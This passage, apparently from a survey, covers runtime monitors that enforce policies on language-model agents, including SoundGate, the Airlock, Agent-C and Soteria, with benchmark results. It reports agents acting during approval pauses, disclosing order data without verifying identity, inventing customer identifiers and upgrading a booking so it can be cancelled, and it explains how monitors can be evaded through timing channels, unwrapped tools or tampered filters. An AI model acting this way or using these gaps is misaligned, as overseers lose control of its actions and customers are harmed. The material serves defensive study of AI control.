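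Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, study this problem for a given set of possible worlds. A sound guard may accept an observation only if every world that matches it passes the checks, and the most permissive sound guard accepts every such observation. It makes no unnecessary refusals if and only if worlds that look the same always require the same decision. If they don't, the owner needs further observations, such as a scan of the email's text. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether k sources of observations are enough is NP-complete, even given a finite table of all worlds and observations.

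David and colleagues' contracts for web-testing agents have limits of this kind. Their monitor records each web request's destination, port, method, size and time, and which agent made it, but not its content. Two requests can therefore have identical records even if only one contains a secret, so the theorem does not rule out a leak inside a permitted request. It also does not rule out an agent conveying information through the timing of permitted requests, because the contracts have no rules about timing. The monitor does not record an agent's intent either, but a policy about actions does not need it.

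The monitor would have to inspect content to cover it, and to cover timing it would need rules about delays or a way to even them out. The owner can also use a stricter policy that ignores content, such as the rule against all sending after a read.

### What the installation has to ensure

David and colleagues call their central condition the *Effect Observability Assumption*. For their agents, it states that every real effect corresponds to a network, file or program execution event, and that the monitor checks every such event before it happens. Whoever installs the monitor has to establish that this condition holds, because their Lean soundness theorem does not prove it.

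**Correct mapping.** In their example, the client authorizes tests on the subdomains of example.com, but computers connect to numerical addresses. Software therefore has to translate the permitted names into addresses and ports, reject private addresses unless the contract lists them, and repeat the translation when a name's address changes. One tool call may also cause several network requests, for instance if a page redirects the agent, and the monitor has to check each one. For disclosures, the monitor relies on labels for the type of data and its destination, so it cannot enforce a rule about unlabelled data.

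Every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, a requirement called **complete mediation**. This is harder to ensure if an agent can acquire new tools while it runs. As in the boot-sector example, no analysis can always determine in advance whether a tool will attempt a forbidden action, but a monitor can check each action as it comes. To make this possible, the new tool must run in a sandbox, where it can act only through the monitor.

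A refused action must not take effect later or by another route. An approval must apply only to the action that the monitor checked. If someone can change a payment's recipient between the check and the payment, the check can't guarantee that the payment follows the policy. Approvals can also go out of date. In an example from Alglave and Cousot, an agent helps a woman renew her passport and records that her application has passed all checks. She then edits a required field. The record is still correct for the old draft, but the agent must check the new one before submitting it.

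**Isolation of the monitor.** The monitor needs the protection from the target described earlier. If the target could reset the one-bit monitor from 1 to 0 after reading a file, it could send again. Schneider notes that any filter that saves time by forwarding only the actions that matter to the automaton needs the same protection. A target that can corrupt the filter can keep actions from reaching the monitor.

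The soundness proof assumes that the monitor handles proposals one at a time. Suppose a policy limits total payments to 100 dollars and an agent proposes two 60-dollar payments at once. If the monitor checks both against a total of 0 before updating it, both pass, and the agent spends 120 dollars. The monitor must therefore check each payment and update the total in one indivisible step.

To enforce rules about which effect comes first, the monitor must also track when each action finishes. Otherwise, it may allow an identity check and then let the agent open the order before the check has finished. It should change its state to "customer identified" only when it has the result. The simplest remedy is to wait for each action to finish before allowing the next, but this prevents parallel work. Actions can still run in parallel if the policy allows them in every order.

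### Where the monitor can stand

A designer can place the monitor in several positions, each of which gives it different information.

| Position | What the monitor can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the agent's tools | The function's name and arguments | Tools that nobody wrapped, and what a tool does internally |
| Web proxy that can read requests | Each request's destination, method and size | Local files and programs, and traffic that does not use the proxy |
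| Operating system | Files, programs and network addresses | The purpose of an action, and the method and content of encrypted requests |

The right position for the monitor depends on the policy. To enforce a 50-dollar limit on refunds, the monitor needs the refund tool's arguments, which are hard to reconstruct from encrypted network traffic. A rule that no process may write outside a certain folder belongs in the operating system, where it covers every program. David and colleagues permit only two HTTP methods, GET and HEAD, so their monitor has to be placed where it can read the method before the request is encrypted. A monitor in the operating system's kernel could restrict network addresses but could not distinguish GET from POST.

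Like Tether, a monitor in the operating system has to infer from system calls what a command did. A wrapper receives the command's meaning directly but covers only the calls that pass through it. Designers can combine the two by using the operating system to block every route except the one through the wrapper.

### SoundGate, a gate outside the agent framework

Software frameworks for building agents let an operator pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that these controls did not reliably stop a run's actions from taking effect. Khan proposes SoundGate, a small program that decides when an action may take effect. It runs outside the frameworks because the failures came from their own scheduling of actions.

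A wrapper around each tool submits the action to the gate and carries it out only if the gate replies "release". The submission names the run and contains a key for the action, which must stay the same if the framework repeats it. It also states whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
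3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

These rules give the gate four properties.

| Property | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Hold until decided | The gate never releases an action that needs approval before someone approves it |
| Reject cancels | The gate never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again |
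| No duplicates | The gate releases each action at most once |
| Fence on cancel | The gate releases nothing more from a run after someone cancels it |

All four are safety properties. The gate does not guarantee that anyone ever decides on a held action, though a timer can reject it after a set period. Nor can the gate recall an action it has already released. It identifies duplicates by their keys, so it misses them if the framework creates a new key for each repetition. If two different actions share a key, it refuses the second.

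Khan verified the gate's decision logic with several tools.

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the gate that handles one operation at a time | Proved the properties |
| TLC | Every order of operations for small numbers of runs and keys | No violation in up to 74,805,201 states |
| TLAPS | The model with any number of runs and keys | Checked all 68 parts of the proof |
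| Loom | The actual Rust code, with two threads at once | No failure in three test programs |

The first three results concern a model of the gate, so Khan also compared the model with the code. They matched on 12 million random operations and on all 14,580 possible transitions in a small case with two runs and two keys. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that they always match. The work uncovered two bugs in earlier versions. One let the gate release the same action twice, and the other let it record an action as both released and rejected. Users still have to trust the compiler, the operating system and the secret key that authenticates approvals.

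In live runs with language models, an action took effect during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs without the gate and in none of 1,200 runs with it. Khan used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, to check whether the gate interferes with legitimate work. In 20 episodes with immediate approval, the gate released all 20 actions that changed data. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action, in episodes that typically lasted more than half a minute. Twenty episodes are too few to show that the agent succeeds as often with the gate as without it.

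The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one can take much longer than writing it. The next table shows the gate's speed on a workstation. The durable version writes each decision to disk before replying, so after a crash and restart the gate can recover what it has released and which runs are cancelled.

| Version | Simultaneous clients | Decisions per second | Median time per decision |
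|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 1 | 16,889 | 0.05 ms |
| In memory | 32 | 374,929 | 0.07 ms |
| Durable | 1 | 124 | 9.7 ms |
| Durable | 128 | 11,984 | 6.9 ms |

Ten milliseconds is short compared with the seconds or minutes a person needs to approve an action. If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the action, so the agent stops working during an outage instead of acting unsupervised.

All of this assumes complete mediation. With wrappers alone, a tool that a developer forgot to wrap acts without any check, and nobody notices. Khan therefore also used Linux to confine the tools' processes. In one setup, the gate is the only network destination they can reach. The integrations with all five Python frameworks still passed their tests under this restriction, and the kernel blocked an external connection from an unwrapped tool. In another test, a kernel filter also blocked file writes,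 local connections to other processes and shared memory, while submissions to the gate still worked. With these restrictions, a forgotten wrapper causes an error message instead of an unchecked action. These methods exist only on Linux, do not cover flaws in the kernel, and protect only the channels that the operator has restricted.

### Isolating the agent

Confinement also simplifies the proof, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) show in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. In their system, an agent must attach to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call cannot break an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is valid. In one example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money and send their passport only to the consulate.

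Such a proof relies on a model of the tool that lists every state that can occur while the tool runs. If the agent can also act outside the Airlock, the list has to include everything the agent might do in the meantime. The *isolation condition* excludes this. It requires that

- the agent change neither the outside world, the Airlock's records nor a running tool, except through calls that the Airlock runs,
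- a running tool receive nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call, and
- what happens during the call not depend on what the agent is computing.

Let E_α be the set of changes that can occur during a call when agent α is present, and let E₀ be the corresponding set when none of the agent's processes is running. Lemma 2 states that, under the isolation condition,

E_α ⊆ E₀ for every agent α.

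We can prove this by deleting the agent's own steps from any sequence of events during a call. By the condition, these steps changed nothing outside the agent and the other steps did not depend on them, so the remaining sequence could also have happened without the agent. The designer can therefore verify a tool's model once, with no agent running, and use that model for every agent, including a malicious one.

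Their payment ledger shows what goes wrong otherwise. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to authorize a payment, it records the maximum amount in the ledger. For each payment j, let rⱼ be the recorded maximum, uⱼ the limit the provider has set and aⱼ the amount charged so far. The system maintains

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j.

Adding these up shows that total charges never exceed the ledger total, which the contract keeps within the budget. The order of the steps matters because if the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, charges could exceed the ledger total before then.

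Suppose the budget is 100 euros, merchants have charged the full 80 euros recorded in the ledger, and the agent has its own access to the account. If the agent pays another 30 euros directly, the ledger still shows 80 euros, but the real total is 110. The designer can prevent this by giving the account's credentials only to the Airlock, which is better than adding such payments to the model of every tool. With those payments in the model, any call might end with the budget exceeded, so no proof would succeed and the Airlock would refuse everything.

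Ciliberto and colleagues note that the agent may keep direct access to a service if the tool models cover everything it could do there and the required properties still hold. Isolating the agent does not restrict other parties, so if the payment provider lets charges exceed a limit by some tolerance, the ledger has to include that tolerance.

### Permitted actions and safe states

A monitor that permits only suitable actions does not necessarily keep the world in a suitable state because, as Alglave and Cousot point out, it cannot control what users and the environment do. In the passport example, even if the monitor permitted every action the agent took, the application may be incomplete because the applicant has just deleted a field.

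Checking each action is enough to prove by induction that all the agent's actions are permitted, but proving that the world is always in a safe state requires showing that every step preserves safety, including steps the monitor doesn't check. The shields for reinforcement learners do this with a model of the environment.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore use two conditions to connect the Airlock's records to the world. *Fidelity* means that the records remain a valid description of the world as both change. *Adequacy* means that if the records comply with the contract and describe the world, the world is safe. Adequacy plays the same role as the condition on h above, except that one record may describe many possible worlds.

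Fidelity depends on what a record states. "The hotel confirmed this room until 1 June" stays true if the hotel later cancels, but "The hotel is holding this room" becomes false. To guarantee that the family has a room, we must also assume that the hotel honours its confirmations until they expire. Authenticating the hotel's message doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because it proves who sent the message but not that its content is true.

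The Airlock also runs its own control step between the agent's calls. If waiting could break the contract, for example because a deadline is near, the control step corrects the situation or ends the contract in the agreed way. Like the proactive monitors described earlier, it can maintain conditions that a monitor could not maintain just by refusing actions. The designer still has to prove that the control step acts early enough for every outside change that the model allows.

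### Can one monitor have all the information?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make a language-model agent safe. They distinguish three questions that become answerable at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest.

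| Question | When it becomes answerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan match the user's instructions and the rules? | Before the robot observes anything | The plan must not schedule visits during rest periods |
| Do present conditions allow the plan? | Once the robot has observed its surroundings | Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure |
| Is the movement itself safe? | While the robot moves | The robot must keep to a lower speed in a dim corridor |

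A check that runs only before the robot sets out cannot detect that room 15 is closed. This part of the argument is convincing, and it applies to software agents too. For example, a shop's monitor cannot determine whether an order qualifies for a refund until it has the order's details.

The argument does not show that the checks need three separate components, because a monitor with memory can store the user's instructions and use them later together with the robot's observations. The shield for the car that brakes before a wall already combines a policy, the current state and a model of the car's motion in one table. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a single component could contain the three stages, but they count this as a hidden version of their architecture. On that reading, the argument shows only that a system needs checks at three times.

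The number of stages also depends on the agent. An agent that only answers emails, for example, has no movement to control. For these agents, the monitor's position may be a greater obstacle than the timing. A web proxy has no access to what the user asked for, even after the request has arrived, unless another component provides it.

Separating the layers is still useful because different teams can verify them with different methods, and an early check can reject a bad plan before the robot sets out. But the layers do not back each other up, because each checks something different. If the first layer misinterprets the user's instructions, the resulting plan may still be feasible and pass the other two checks. Bensalem and colleagues calculate the probability that the whole system works by multiplying the probabilities that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have worked. If this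 probability is 99% for each of three layers, the whole system works with a probability of about 97%.

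## Enforcing policies on language-model agents

Shops and airlines write their rules in ordinary sentences for human employees, but a monitor can enforce those rules only as exact conditions on tool calls. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, handles every step from translating a written rule to refusing a call that violates it. Like any monitor, it controls only the calls that pass through it.

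### From a written rule to a formula

The policies come from τ-bench. They include the rule from earlier sections that a shop's agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. The written version applies to every task and accepts an email address or a name and ZIP code. For the tool that opens an order, the formal rule amounts to this:

for every call c to get_order_details there is an earlier call e to find_user_id_by_email such that e returned a customer and not an error, the order in c exists, and its owner is the customer that e returned.

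The list of past calls doesn't show who owns an order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database, using read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

The formula adds a requirement missing from the sentence, that the customer must own the order. It also covers only one tool and one way of confirming an identity, so the rest of the sentence needs further rules. In a second example, the shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula for this rule requires that the payment method match the one recorded for the order, or that its identifier contain the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not check that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another rule or the refund tool does so, the formula is weaker than the sentence.

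### Checking and regenerating a call

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses the automated solver Z3 to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. Earlier sections called a trace with such a continuation a good prefix.

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li gives an order number and wants to return a camera. If the agent first proposes opening the order, Agent-C refuses the call because its solver finds no compliant continuation. Kamath and colleagues also ran this task with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. That agent opened the order and disclosed its details without verifying the customer's identity.

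The rule language does not allow conditions on the output of the call under review. That output is observable-only, meaning the monitor can see it but not prevent it, so the monitor could not enforce a rule that the output might break.

After a refusal, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. It has two methods.

- With open-weight models, it controls the generation itself. The model produces the function's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call breaks a rule, it goes back to the function's name and makes the same choice less likely.
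- Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probabilities this requires. Agent-C then discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C issues a harmless call that only records an error message, which the model reads on its next turn. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the first method used about 360 output tokens per turn in the shop and the second about 600. The agent also completed more tasks with the first method (42.1%) than with the second (36.5%).

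### What the theorem covers

Let Ψ be the set of formal rules. Theorem 2 states that if a trace τ complies with Ψ and Agent-C returns the tool call a, then τa also complies with Ψ. This holds because only one line of the algorithm returns a call proposed by the model, and the algorithm reaches that line only if the solver has found a compliant continuation. The error-message call cannot break a rule because no rule mentions it. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C treats the call as refused, so a slow solver can block useful calls but does not affect soundness. Theorem 3 extends the result to whole runs by the same kind of induction as for security automata.

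Theorem 3 applies only to runs that end normally. This matters because developers can also write rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". Such a rule has no bad prefixes, so Agent-C cannot enforce it. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C only marks the run as ending in an error.

### Results on customer-service tasks

The tests used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised *conformance*, the share of runs without a violation, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The next table covers the ordinary tasks, where a task counts as a success only if the agent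 completed it without a violation.

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Success rose slightly in all four cases. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, since completed tasks that previously counted as failures because of a violation now count as successes. The table therefore does not show that the agents completed more tasks.

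The difference was larger on the adversarial tasks. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policy in only 23.5% of the adversarial shop tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 29.4% (5 of 17).

Newer models have superseded both of these, so the figures without Agent-C are weak evidence of how current models would behave. The 100% conformance with Agent-C does not depend on the model. Qwen3-8B, which conformed in 23.5% of ordinary shop tasks by itself, also reached 100% with Agent-C.

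### What 100% conformance means

If conformance means satisfying the formal rules, and Agent-C blocks every call that would break one, then 100% conformance follows from the theorem. A lower figure would have revealed a bug in the program. The 100% is therefore good evidence that the implementation works, but no evidence that the formal rules capture the written policy. If a rule in the written policy were missing from the formal rules, the monitor would not enforce it and the score would not count its violations. For example, a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the refund formula above.

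Other measurements are more informative because they don't depend on the formulas. τ-bench measures completion by comparing the final database with a reference, so rules that were much too strict would lower the completion rate. For the adversarial tasks, Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful calls by hand, and Agent-C's agents never completed them. This result is weaker evidence because their table of metrics defines harm as completing the harmful task *and* breaking the policy, so 100% conformance guarantees a harm score of zero.

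A better test would have people who had not seen the formulas read the transcripts and judge them against the written policy.

### Soteria

When a monitor refuses a tool call, the agent has to find another way to proceed. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that a program verifies before the agent uses any tool.

The plan is a graph. Its nodes are stages of the task, and its edges are tool calls with conditions on when the agent may make them. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. A language model might write a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. The airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, examines every path through the plan, finds one that cancels without this check, and rejects the plan. The model receives the error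 and tries again, up to eight times.

Dafny also verifies that every call has valid inputs and that the plan never gets stuck. To keep plans short, the model can build them from verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent uses the plan as a checklist and may deviate from it. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the formal rules, whether or not the plan passed verification. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can find the next permitted step in the plan.

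He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 longer tasks with files and documents. Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, while no competing method exceeded 93%. The bracketed figures in the table count only tasks completed without a violation. Soteria has no bracketed figure because it had no violations.

| Model | Airline: no monitor | Airline: Soteria | Shop: no monitor | Shop: Soteria | Files: no monitor | Files: Soteria |
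|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% (34%) | 60% | 27% (20%) | 35% | 12% (2%) | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% (28%) | 62% | 38% (34%) | 46% | 14% (2%) | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% (30%) | 70% | 39% (32%) | 56% | 16% (5%) | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% (52%) | 88% | 54% (47%) | 90% | 30% (12%) | 19% |

Agents completed more airline and shop tasks with Soteria than without it, even if policy violations are ignored when counting completed tasks. On the file tasks, two of the four models completed fewer with Soteria.

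These figures come from single runs. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, averaged 48.0%. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so Soteria's advantage is uncertain for that model. Soteria replans at every turn of a conversation, which made airline tasks 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive as without a monitor. It was cheaper on the file tasks, which need only one plan.

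The safety guarantee comes from the monitor. With verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash still broke a rule in 42% of airline tasks. The plan helps most with rules that a monitor can't enforce, such as one requiring the agent to read back every file it writes. A verified plan includes this step on every path to completion, but the agent may still skip it, so for such rules the 100% figure is a test result rather than a guarantee.

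An agent that conforms to the formal rules may still violate the written policy. In one task, an agent without a monitor upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the written policy doesn't permit, but none of their formal rules on cancelling and modifying reservations forbids it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and checked that the customer had not yet flown could cancel it with 100% conformance.

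### AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Each AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. An ordinary program evaluates the rules, so the same situation always gets the same verdict, but AgentSpec has no theorem like Agent-C's. Its rules also cannot express conditions on the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. This limitation may explain why AgentSpec reached only 84% conformance in the shop when Kamath and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-32B. In tests by He and colleagues, its conformance ranged from 47% to 93%. Both groups were comparing AgentSpec with their own systems and wrote its rules themselves.

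VeriGuard, from Google, has a language model write the checking program. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that VeriGuard verifies this program against a formal specification in advance and then uses it as a runtime monitor. This guarantees that the program meets its specification, but someone still has to make sure the specification is correct.

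### Translating written policies

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. They report that when language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Both figures come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024).

Planetarium contains descriptions of puzzles, such as stacking blocks into a tower, rather than policies. The model has to state each puzzle's starting position and goal formally. Zuo and colleagues convert the model's answer and the correct one into graphs, add any facts that the goal implies, and check whether the graphs have the same structure. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. According to the survey, the 34.2% comes from the best model with extra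 training for the task.

The percentages do not predict how well a current model translates a policy, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and a puzzle with dozens of facts is very different from a rule about refunds. But the gap between 94.4% and 24.8% illustrates how a formal text can pass every automatic check and still mean something different from the original. A company with a new policy also has no correct translation to compare its own with.

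Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy document. An agent using these rules had 100% conformance and 42.1% success, the same as with the handwritten rules. The equal success suggests that the generated rules blocked no more useful work than the handwritten ones, although they included some unnecessary checks. The conformance figure is informative only if conformance was scored against the handwritten rules.

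People who write formal rules can validate them in several ways, each of which finds different errors. In the work by He and colleagues, a language model drafted the formulas. The researchers then went through the policy clause by clause to check that each enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula, which can reveal missing rules. The process took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the test results, so part of the validation relied on the same tasks as the evaluation. Dantas and colleagues describe translation tools that ask the user about ambiguous requirements or split long ones into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors but do not eliminate them.

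Another approach is to examine what the rules block. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote small programs that check proposed changes to an airline's database. They counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution makes the blocked change.

| What the check blocks | Blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an ineligible reservation | 161 | 0 |
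| Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 40 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was almost always wrong, even though it was deterministic and written from the policy. An audit like this can find rules that are too strict but not rules that are missing, because a missing rule never blocks anything.

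### Does enforcement cost completed tasks?

Blocking can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Reddy and colleagues, however, found that their checks raised an agent's success rate by 12 percentage points. Both groups used customer-service tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

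In the study by Sah and colleagues, one language model planned the next step, proposed an action, and then judged the proposal with the policy in its prompt. A refused proposal went back for revision, but after three refusals in a row the last version ran anyway. The table compares this setup with the same model acting alone.

| Agent and domain | Completed, alone | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, alone | Completed safely, with verifier |
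|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without the verifier, so enforcement does not explain the low figures. The measurable drawback was that verified agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study and give it their lowest certainty rating.

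Most of the violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer declined to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. A verifier that reads only text can easily miss invented details like these. Agent-C's example rule would also miss them if they matched the order's owner, because it does not check where an email address came from. Soteria's rules can require that a value come from the output of an earlier call, and Sah and colleagues recommend this kind of exact check.

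The 94% figure probably overstates how well the verifier worked. Three refusals in a row occurred in only 28 of 1,980 episodes. Agents completed far more tasks than that with a violation, and in most of those tasks the verifier must have approved the forbidden action.

Reddy and colleagues' checks are programs that read the airline's database. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

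Blocking helped because this airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. A forbidden cancellation then leaves the database in the wrong state, and the task fails without any error message. In 78% of the failures, the agent had received no sign that anything was wrong. A block gives the agent a message it can respond to. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, since the checks rely on the database rather than the customer's story. Agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16 runs.

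Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the shop, the tools already reject most forbidden requests, so additional checks have little left to prevent. Success on eight shop tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in one check, though the difference could be due to chance.

Both studies measured how often the final database was correct, so the different definitions of success do not explain the contrast. But they used different agents, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of exact checking. Kamath and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing several monitors with the same agent, Qwen3-32B.

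| Monitor | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec (exact rules) | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C (exact rules and regeneration) | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The judge cut the success rate in the shop domain by more than half, while both systems with exact rules raised success rates in both domains. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C in the airline domain, so Agent-C's guarantee did not always come with the highest success rate.

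However, exact rules do not always help. When He and colleagues tested AgentSpec with their four models, success rose for three on the airline tasks but fell for all four on the shop tasks. This fits the explanation that checks add little where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. Qwen3-32B may have gained on the shop tasks because it broke the rules so often without a monitor.

Whether an agent completes its task also depends on how it responds to a block. In one of the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues' agent repeatedly hit the same block and failed all five attempts. Agent-C and Soteria help the agent after a block by generating another call or pointing to the next step of a verified plan.
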